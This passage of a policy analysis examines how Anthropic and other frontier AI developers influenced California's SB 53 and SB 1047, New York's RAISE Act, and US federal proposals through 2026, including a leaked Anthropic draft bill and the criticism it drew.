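The companies' part in this is harder to establish. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records that an industry group with ties to Google opposed the RAISE Act. A Taiwanese news report, 張 (2026), *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, claims that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all lobbied against the act for a year and came out in favour a month after Hochul signed it. The report cites no documents or named witnesses, so it is weak evidence, though it does justify checking New York's lobbying records. If the report is right about Anthropic, the company supported the act only after opposing a stronger version of it.

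### Would SB 53 have passed anyway?

Leicht wrote that SB 53's success was "somewhat politically overdetermined either way", meaning it had enough other reasons to pass. He described this as his impression and gave no evidence, but the votes mostly support him.

Nobody voted against the bill in its three Senate committees, and it passed the full Senate 37–0 in May 2025, more than three months before Anthropic endorsed it. An Assembly committee had also passed an earlier version 10–0. Three advocacy groups, none of which builds frontier models, sponsored the bill: Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Nearly 50 organisations supported it, including large unions, the University of California and the state Democratic Party. Anthropic was not yet on the Senate's list of supporters, which staff had last checked the day after the company's endorsement.

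Support shrank after that. The Assembly passed the bill 45–7 on a preliminary count, and the Senate approved the final version 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The bill needed only 21 votes in the Senate. Anthropic's endorsement is unlikely to have decided the vote in either chamber.

Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous AI safety bill, SB 1047, and had not said whether he would sign SB 53 when Anthropic endorsed it. OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53* called the endorsement "a rare and major win" when technology groups were lobbying against the bill. OpenAI was asking Newsom for a different approach, so it surely helped that another leading developer was asking him to sign.

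But Newsom already had good reasons to sign. When he vetoed SB 1047, he said California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He then commissioned an expert report on how to regulate frontier models, and Wiener built SB 53 around its recommendations. The legislature had also removed most of what made SB 1047 controversial. A veto would have meant rejecting a mild version of his own experts' advice. He would probably have signed without Anthropic, and its endorsement likely raised the odds modestly.

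A better argument for Anthropic than its endorsement of SB 53 is that the legislature would have had no common practice to turn into law if no company had adopted a safety framework in 2023. SB 53 might then have looked as speculative as its critics said. This counts in favour of having at least one willing developer at the frontier, but how much it counts in favour of Anthropic depends on how long other companies would have taken without it. OpenAI published a framework three months after Anthropic did, when ARC Evals and the British government were already promoting the idea. OpenAI may have moved faster because of Anthropic, but a year's delay would still have left several frameworks in place when California wrote SB 53.

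### Promises that a company can rewrite

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own safety framework but lets the developer decide what to commit to in it. The developer can change those commitments at any time, as long as it publishes any significant change and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can seek a fine if a developer breaks a commitment, but not if the developer withdraws the commitment first.

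In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. On 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to stop regardless of what rivals did. The new version separated the measures Anthropic would take on its own from those it thought the whole industry should take.

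Anthropic blamed inconclusive tests, unresponsive governments and the danger of leaving the lead to less careful rivals. It also said some of the strictest safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve alone.

METR had foreseen the problem of rivals in 2023, when it suggested that a developer could reserve the right to continue development if other companies' work posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's original exception was much narrower. It covered an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, but not ordinary commercial competition.

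The revision is awkward for Anthropic's case for SB 53. In its endorsement, the company warned that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes. Within six months, with the law in force, it had weakened its own central promise. The law's disclosure rules meant that a company in Anthropic's position could not have made the change in secret. Disclosure is useful because it lets employees, journalists and legislators object to a change, but it does not stop a company from training a dangerous model.

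The law may discourage strong promises, because a company can be penalized for breaking a precise commitment, such as pausing at a set threshold, but it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to "consider appropriate measures." SB 53 limits this a little by listing the topics a framework must cover, but it sets no minimum standard for any of them.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving companies this freedom. Amodei told KQED that the precise tests in SB 1047 would have been too rigid and would quickly have gone out of date (*SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*). Anthropic's own 2023 policy became outdated in the same way. But legislators could set a standard without fixing the tests in law. They could let an agency reject weak frameworks, require outside audits, or prohibit unreasonable risks and let courts decide which risks are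 unreasonable. Earlier versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act contained the audits and the prohibition, but the final laws contain neither.

New York has kept more room to tighten its rules, because its new office can write regulations, including further reporting requirements, without waiting for the legislature. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports Hochul saying that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026.

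## California's SB 1047: what company letters changed

California's SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, is the best-documented attempt by a frontier developer to change a bill. Anthropic listed the changes it wanted in a dated letter, legislators amended the bill about three weeks later, and anyone can compare the texts.

### The bill before the letter

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, none of which builds frontier models. The Senate passed it 32–1 in May.

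The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, put the computing threshold for new models at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model.

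Under the June text, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol before training. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The developer also had to be able to shut the model down and could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2028, the developer would also need an outside auditor's certificate before release.

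A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would issue guidance, accredit auditors and adjust the computing threshold. Company officers would certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The attorney general could seek fines of up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, and up to 30% for later violations. Cloud companies would have to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

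### Anthropic's fifteen requests

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company agreed that AI could cause catastrophes and that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to prevent them. It objected to the state deciding in advance what a good safety protocol should contain, because nobody yet knew which practices worked. Anthropic had spent months drafting its own safety framework and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the framework to a product launch.

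It proposed deterrence instead. Each large developer would design and publish its own protocol, and the state would step in before any harm only if a protocol was missing, ignored or misdescribed, or if a catastrophe was imminent. After a catastrophe, a poor protocol would count against the developer in court. The argument is that developers know more than officials about what makes a model safe. But deterrence works worst for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns, however many people it has harmed.

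In its letter, Anthropic made six main requests and nine that it called minor. It promised to support the bill only if legislators accepted all of them. Calvin, who was a policy lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, lists Wiener's changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares the requests with the text that both houses passed, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024).

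| Anthropic's request | Final bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm occurs, enforce only against missing, ignored or misdescribed protocols and imminent catastrophic risks | Fines for safety violations only after harm or for an imminent threat, but court orders and audits remain | Partly met |
| Consider the protocol's quality when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Yes, with related factors | Met |
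| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but an existing agency takes over its main powers | Partly met |
| Drop the rule that developers and cloud companies charge uniform prices | Dropped | Met |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Kept | Refused |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Also protects reports of any model that poses an unreasonable risk | Refused |
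| Demand less precision and reproducibility in testing plans | Specific tests on record before release, not before training, but still replicable | Partly met |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before the required tests are done | Exempts "reasonable evaluation" from the pre-release duties | Met |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Removed | Met |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from "critical harm", and delete its catch-all clause | Neither, though a federal contract prevails if it conflicts with the safety duties | Refused |
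| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the state | Publish it and also send it to the attorney general | Partly met |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Simpler duties, but contractors still covered | Partly met |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million, with no 10% rule | Partly met |
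| Replace deletion of a dangerous model with secure storage | No longer names deletion as a remedy, but doesn't mention secure storage | Partly met |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, not 72 hours | 72 hours | Refused |

Of Anthropic's 15 requests, four were met, seven were partly met and four were refused. Counting each partial success as half a point gives a score of 7.5 out of 15. A more generous scorer could count the abolition of the Division and the publication of protocols as full successes.

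The most important change limited enforcement before a catastrophe, but the final bill still allowed fines for an imminent threat to public safety and court orders against any violation. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* therefore overstated the change when it reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. In one respect, legislators conceded more than Anthropic had asked for. Anthropic's plan would have let the state penalise a developer for having no safety protocol, but under the final text the state could get a court order against that developer and could not fine it until harm or an imminent threat followed.

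Wiener also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. Anthropic had criticised the old standard and used the new phrase in its letter, but had not listed the change among its requests. The fines stayed at 10% and 30%, but were now based on the cost of computing power alone. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that meant up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

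The final bill expanded some duties. It required developers to publish redacted versions of their safety protocols, which the June text would have kept in the state's files. Yearly audits would start in 2026, two years earlier than in the June text, but developers no longer needed an auditor's certificate to release a model.

### How many of the changes were Anthropic's

Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from Anthropic, though not everything it wanted, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. As the bill's author, Wiener is a more reliable source on this than Anthropic, which lobbied him. But he also had a reason to be generous with credit, because his bill had few supporters in the industry.

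Several changes had other sources. By June, Wiener had already promised to work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee to restructure enforcement. The June text already listed the quality of a developer's protocol among the factors for model jury instructions. The startup investor Y Combinator had claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, which Brookings rebutted when explaining the perjury clause. Calvin attributes the end of uniform pricing to complaints from startups as well as larger companies. Legislators also amended the bill in early July, so some differences between the June and final texts may predate the letter.

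The closest match between Anthropic's proposals and the August text is the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. The June text had no such dollar figure, Anthropic proposed $10 million, and the August text used that number, though Calvin describes the change as protection for open-source developers, who publish their models for others to modify. Anthropic probably deserves substantial credit for the threshold, the publication of protocols and the end of the Division. It deserves much less for the perjury clause and the factors for judging reasonable care.

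### Who supported the amended bill

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now "halfway" between Anthropic's own version and the original. The company believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. It said companies like itself could manage compliance, which answered a common industry complaint. It did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, and it set out its remaining worries about audits, court orders issued before harm occurs, and whistleblower rules.

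The same letter warned that disclosure alone might let companies declare very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval. Anthropic wanted stronger incentives as well, such as liability or insurance rules. A year later it endorsed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

The amendments did not win over the other large developers. OpenAI opposed the bill that same week, arguing that such rules should be federal (Fortune, 2024). Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill" (Senator Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). Google and Meta also opposed it (ABC News, *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*). Meta, which lets others download and build on its Llama models, worried that the bill would harm open-source development. Its state policy manager had called SB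 1047 "a really hard bill to red line and fix" (Los Angeles Times, *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, 2024).

Trade groups also continued to oppose the bill. On 23 August, a business coalition told the Assembly that no amount of fine-tuning could fix it (California Chamber of Commerce, *Floor Alert*, 2024). On the day of the amendments, eight California Democrats in Congress had asked Newsom to veto the bill. In a follow-up letter, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems".

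Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains frontier models, backed the bill on 27 August and called it a "tough call". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, supported it too. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Newsom in a letter to sign the bill, although three of those companies or their parents opposed it. The Assembly committee had already opened its June analysis with an open letter from current and former OpenAI staff, who wrote that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

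### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended version 30–9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine, even though the amendments had made the bill easier on developers. Lobbying had intensified over the summer, so the amendments may have prevented a larger loss of votes, but the Senate votes do not show that they gained support.

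They may have mattered more in the Appropriations Committee, which could have stopped the bill but passed it with the amendments. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of the changes might make the bill more likely to pass.

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of large systems. He rejected the view that California should leave the problem to the federal government.

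Zvi Mowshowitz criticized this reasoning in his newsletter, thezvi. He argued that the state must ensure developers build powerful systems safely, because nobody can enforce limits on what people later do with an unsafe one. Newsom's point about smaller models also seems a better argument for covering more of them than for covering none.

Anthropic had wanted to keep the size threshold that Newsom disliked, and in its August letter it cited the fact that smaller companies would be largely exempt as a point in the bill's favour. Newsom's veto message did not mention audits, whistleblowers or reporting deadlines, which were among Anthropic's remaining complaints. Both Newsom and Anthropic wanted rules that could adapt to the technology, but so did many other people. If the message gives his real reasons, resolving Anthropic's remaining complaints would not have saved the bill. But he may have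 had other reasons, as he was under pressure from much of the technology industry and from senior members of his own party.

### Two readings

Anthropic's defenders can argue that it made workable a bill that most of the industry strongly opposed. It kept the requirement for safety protocols, helped make them public, and then told the governor that a frontier developer could accept the result. Supporters of the seat-at-the-table argument say a frontier developer can give politicians this kind of industry cover, and OpenAI, Google and Meta offered nothing like it.

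Critics can argue that Anthropic used most of its influence to weaken the bill and had little left to help pass it. It asked for fifteen concessions, got about half of what it wanted, and responded with a list of pros and cons. Consumer Watchdog expressed the critics' view of the amendments in the headline *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*. A year later, Anthropic criticized the bill more harshly than it had to Newsom, writing that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" it.

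Both accounts fit the public facts. They differ mainly on how much the amendments changed the bill's chance of becoming law, and nobody has published evidence on that. If the amendments removed a fifth of the bill's safety value, they were worth making only if they raised its chance of becoming law by at least a quarter, for example from 20% to 25%.

Wicks or her staff could say whether the committee would have blocked the bill without the amendments. Wiener's drafts from 23 July to 15 August would show which changes he had already decided to make. Records from the governor's office could show whether anyone there asked Anthropic for a plain endorsement, or saw its letter as a reason to hesitate. If Newsom had settled on a veto by early August, the concessions did nothing to win him over and an endorsement would have failed too. If he was still undecided in September, Anthropic's caution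 looks much more damaging to the bill.

The amendments probably helped the bill pass the Assembly. A firm endorsement from Anthropic probably would not have prevented the veto, but the company had little to lose by giving one, since it had already concluded that the bill was likely to do more good than harm.

### The five premises

Anthropic had access, and its position as a frontier developer helped. Russell Wald of Stanford's AI institute complained that the amendments appeased "a couple of leading AI companies" and did little for universities and open-source developers. This supports the weak version of the argument, that rule makers listen to developers more than to others. It doesn't support the strong version, because three advocacy groups sponsored the bill and one of their lawyers wrote the public guide to its amendments.

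Access also led to influence over the bill's text. The frontier developers disagreed about the final decision, and the governor's veto gave OpenAI, Google and Meta the outcome they wanted. If having a frontier model gets a company a hearing, it does so for opponents of regulation too, and a safety-minded developer who joins them adds a voice without removing any of theirs.

Anthropic used its influence partly for safety. It wanted developers to publish their safety protocols, which would have let outsiders check them, and to share liability for catastrophes. But it also sought a longer deadline for reporting incidents, narrower protection for whistleblowers and the removal of checks on cloud customers. For each of these changes, its letter gives reasons that sound sincere, such as the risk that a 72-hour deadline would distract people from responding to an incident. Each change would also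 have reduced what the law required of developers or their suppliers. The letters don't show whether safety or lighter requirements mattered more to the company, and there is no public record of what it said in meetings.

People without a frontier model could have made many of the same requests, and some did. They were also able to get a strict bill through both houses despite opposition from most of the industry. Anthropic, unlike them, could vouch from experience that a frontier developer could afford to comply, but its assurance did not persuade Newsom.

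Because the bill never became law, it produced no direct benefit to weigh against the downsides of building frontier models. Any benefit had to come through SB 53, and Anthropic shares credit for that law with the sponsors who first put the issue before the legislature. SB 53 sets a 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents and doesn't give contractors whistleblower protection. Anthropic had asked for both provisions in July 2024 without fully getting them.

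## US federal rules: testimony, pledges and draft bills

Frontier developers have testified and negotiated in Washington since the spring of 2023. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on catastrophic risks from AI. The companies had signed two sets of voluntary commitments, one with each president. An executive order that built on the first set lasted less than fifteen months.

### The first hearings and promises

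On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. Congress never created one. In May 2025, he told another Senate committee that requiring developers to get government approval before releasing models would be disastrous. A company keeps its access to policymakers when its position changes, which is a risk for anyone who values that access because of the policies the company supports now.

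These hearings also included three witnesses who were not building frontier models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, testified alongside Altman and also asked for an agency. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified with Amodei that July.

Also in July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, voluntarily promised President Biden that they would have outsiders test their models before release, guard the models against theft and help people recognise AI-made content. Biden's executive order of October 2023 made some of this compulsory. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to notify the government and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. California's bills used the same computing threshold.

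### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill by one vote. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The clause would have made SB 53, a bill then before California's legislature, nearly useless.

The frontier developers disagreed about the ban. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep it. OpenAI had asked the White House in March for relief from state AI laws. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times, arguing that ten years was far too long for such a fast-moving technology, and asked for a federal transparency standard instead.

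Like Anthropic, 40 state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors and many child-safety groups opposed the ban. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort to save it. He agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten it to five years and add exceptions. Tennessee had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day later and joined Democrats in moving to strike the whole clause. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it on 1 July.

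A five-year ban might have survived if Blackburn had stuck to the deal, so the result was less safe than the lopsided vote makes it look. She said she changed her mind because children and artists needed protection, which were the concerns of the states and the advocacy groups.

Amodei describes a larger role for Anthropic. In a post on X on 7 December 2026, reproduced in full in 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026), he says that Anthropic put substantial resources into fighting several attempts at preemption, mostly in private. Outsiders can't check the private part. Anthropic's break with most of the industry made it harder to present the ban as something every AI company needed, but the opposition was broad enough that the ban would probably have failed even without Anthropic's opposition.

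Supporters of preemption failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill in December 2025, and Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Proposals in the summer of 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, revived preemption in a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people used the models. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and could be fined up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety requirements.

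Trahan's office wrote that the California, New York and Illinois safety laws would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Daily fines would have been a much stronger threat than California's maximum of $1 million per violation. But states could not have added rules for three years, however the technology changed. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. His group had already bought advertisements in Trahan's home state.

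Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework the same month, alongside Amodei's essay on AI policy. The framework covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations by developers that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. It addresses four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. Developers would have to hire a qualified independent evaluator and publish regular risk reports. The government could block or deter dangerous releases, with fines tied to a company's global revenue. Anthropic opposed any preemption of state law unless Congress passed something at least as strong as the framework.

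In the essay, Amodei compared the system he wanted to the Federal Aviation Administration, which tests and certifies aircraft. He explained that Anthropic had at first asked only for transparency because it thought, as in its letter on SB 1047, that it was too early for detailed rules. The company hoped disclosure would provide the evidence for better laws later.

That reasoning was defensible, but as a result Anthropic spent its first three years of federal access asking mainly for disclosure, and did not get even that. In his December post, Amodei writes that Anthropic was the first large AI company to support tests and audits that could stop a release, though Altman's 2023 licensing proposal came very close to that.

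On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main duties as risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk, with more required of larger developers. The sponsors wanted uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state ones.

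OpenAI changed its position in September. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. A year earlier, he had asked California to accept compliance with federal or international frameworks in place of its own law. He now wrote that states should keep strengthening their rules until Congress acted, and he endorsed four more California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to back. He attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities.

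Anthropic's supporters can count this as a success, since OpenAI adopted a position that Anthropic had published three months earlier. But it also weakens the argument that Anthropic's policy influence justifies building frontier AI. If a jump in capabilities alone made OpenAI ask for binding rules, a frontier developer would have asked Congress for them that autumn even if Anthropic had never existed. However, Lehane's explanation is OpenAI's own account of its motives, and the company may also have worried about looking less responsible than its closest rival.

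### A stalled bill and a signed accord

The Senate was working on a stricter bill than the House. Majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar led the talks. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the plan was to give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could have demanded proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

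Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported on 15 September that two other senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. The same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of consensus partly to Trump, who still opposed regulation.

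Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the leadership talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce a bill before the November election. That day, one senator also blocked an AI bill by objecting to it, since the Senate can pass a bill quickly only if nobody objects. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had by then publicly asked for mandatory federal rules, but their agreement was not enough to overcome the president's reluctance and the Senate's procedures.

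The companies had more success with the White House, which asked less of them. Also on 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. (The administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November.) The companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors.

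A White House task force has since given the companies until 31 December to hire the auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Reuters reported on 3 December that the safety teams are due by the same date, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies must therefore hire their auditors a month before those standards are due.

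Outside auditors are an improvement on the 2023 promises, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both asked for independent evaluation. But the Accord is voluntary. It can't give an agency new powers to stop a release, and the next president could drop it as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying the bill represented the proposals in the Advanced AI Framework. The draft is rare evidence of what a frontier developer asks for in private, and anyone can compare it with the company's public requests.

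Under the bill's terms, as Stanciuc (2026) sets them out in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, a developer's models would go to an independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department. The developer could pay the evaluator, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the department. To stop a model, the department would have to petition a federal court and make its own case.

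The court could block the model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court might not be able to block a model that would probably help someone cause a disaster in two years' time.

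Anthropic took the two figures from California law, which uses them to define the risks that a developer has to assess and write about. The June draft in the House used nearly the same figures for the same purpose. Anthropic's draft instead used them, together with the word "imminent", to determine when the government could step in. A threshold that is reasonable for risk assessment can be much too high for government intervention.

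*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act as it stood in July. The table follows that comparison, except that the House figures in the first row come from the June draft.

| Clause | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 people killed or seriously injured, as a condition for blocking | Nearly the same figures in the June draft, as a definition of catastrophic risk |
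| Outside evaluation | Required | Required |
| Standards for evaluators | None; evaluators certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards | Standards and licensing |
| Federal power to block a model | Only through a court, which gives no deference to the department or the evaluators | Easier to use |
| State safety laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | Preempted | Preempted |
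| State laws on child safety | Kept | Kept |
| State power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Removed from legislatures and courts | Not removed |
| Developers' security | Stronger provisions | Weaker provisions |
| Escaped models and automated AI research | Specific provisions | Less developed |

Anthropic's draft was therefore stricter than the FRONTIER Act on security and on two of the newest dangers. It was weaker on who checks the models and what happens when a model fails a check. These weaknesses matter more, because a duty to protect the public from an escaped model does little if nobody reliable is looking for the problem.

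Safety advocates criticised the draft within hours. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The ban on result-based fees would not have prevented this, because a developer who disliked one evaluator's findings could hire another the next year.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it required courts to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but did not require them to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model, because it closed off other routes. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, objected that anyone who preempts state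 laws should at least create a federal system that can change. Under this draft, only another act of Congress could have tightened the rules.

The draft also fell short of Anthropic's own framework. In June, the company had asked governments to help set standards for evaluators, and Amodei had written that the government should authorise and inspect any private evaluators. The draft included neither measure. Amodei's comparison with aviation doesn't fit the draft either. A regulator must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers, whereas under the draft a developer could release a model unless a court blocked it.

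### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics a few days later. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces much of the reply and disputes it point by point. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted. He promised to revise the preemption language so that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. He was also open to changing the risk thresholds.

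His best argument was that some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit regulation at the state or federal level. If he is right, a bill without preemption may never pass, and so would protect nobody. But Anthropic's framework had required more in return for preemption than the draft did.

Cimino compared the court petition for blocking a model to existing powers over urgent workplace and chemical hazards. He said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz replied that a mistake with those ordinary dangers hurts a limited number of people, while a mistake with a frontier model might be permanent. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down before arguing the case in court.

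Anthropic had grounds to fear abuse, since the administration had used its powers against the company's models that June. The June framework had already called for safeguards against misuse of a blocking power, so Anthropic did not invent the concern to defend the leaked text. Hashim reads the draft as an attempt by a company targeted by a "capricious executive branch" to protect itself. That reading seems right, and it doesn't imply that anyone at Anthropic acted in bad faith.

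Amodei added another defence in his December post. He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models never has to develop a disciplined process and may end up approving them too easily, while one that has to justify its decisions to a court will work more carefully, so a rule that sounds lax can be strict in practice. He said Anthropic had learned from training and releasing models how rules can backfire.

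Amodei's argument supports judicial review, but not this version of it. Under the plan the Senate negotiators were considering, a court could also review every block, and the agency would still have to defend its reasons. The two versions differ in who has to go to court and whether the model stays available in the meantime. The argument doesn't justify omitting a deadline, using self-certified evaluators or letting a court disregard the harm of inaction. It also depends on knowledge of how agencies and courts behave, which an administrative lawyer is more likely to have than someone who trains models.

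According to the post, which 凤凰网科技 translated, Amodei had not read the draft. He had read SB 1047 repeatedly and spent weeks on it, but he saw the federal text as a quick, practical exercise rather than a serious attempt to pass a law. He took responsibility for mistakenly packaging the text to look like a finished bill and for making the preemption too broad. He maintained that Anthropic had asked for the same things everywhere, in private and in public.

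The leaked draft contradicts that last claim on evaluator standards and on the conditions for preemption. It doesn't confirm the old rumour that Anthropic is privately hostile to regulation, because a hostile company would be unlikely to propose independent evaluation and stricter security. Carelessness could explain the contradictions, but congressional staff could see only the text. If a member had copied it into a bill, its legal effect would have been the same whether or not the chief executive had read it.

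### Where Congress stands

Seven weeks after the leak, Congress had three serious proposals, two of which Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe as the strongest so far. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, without preempting stronger state laws.

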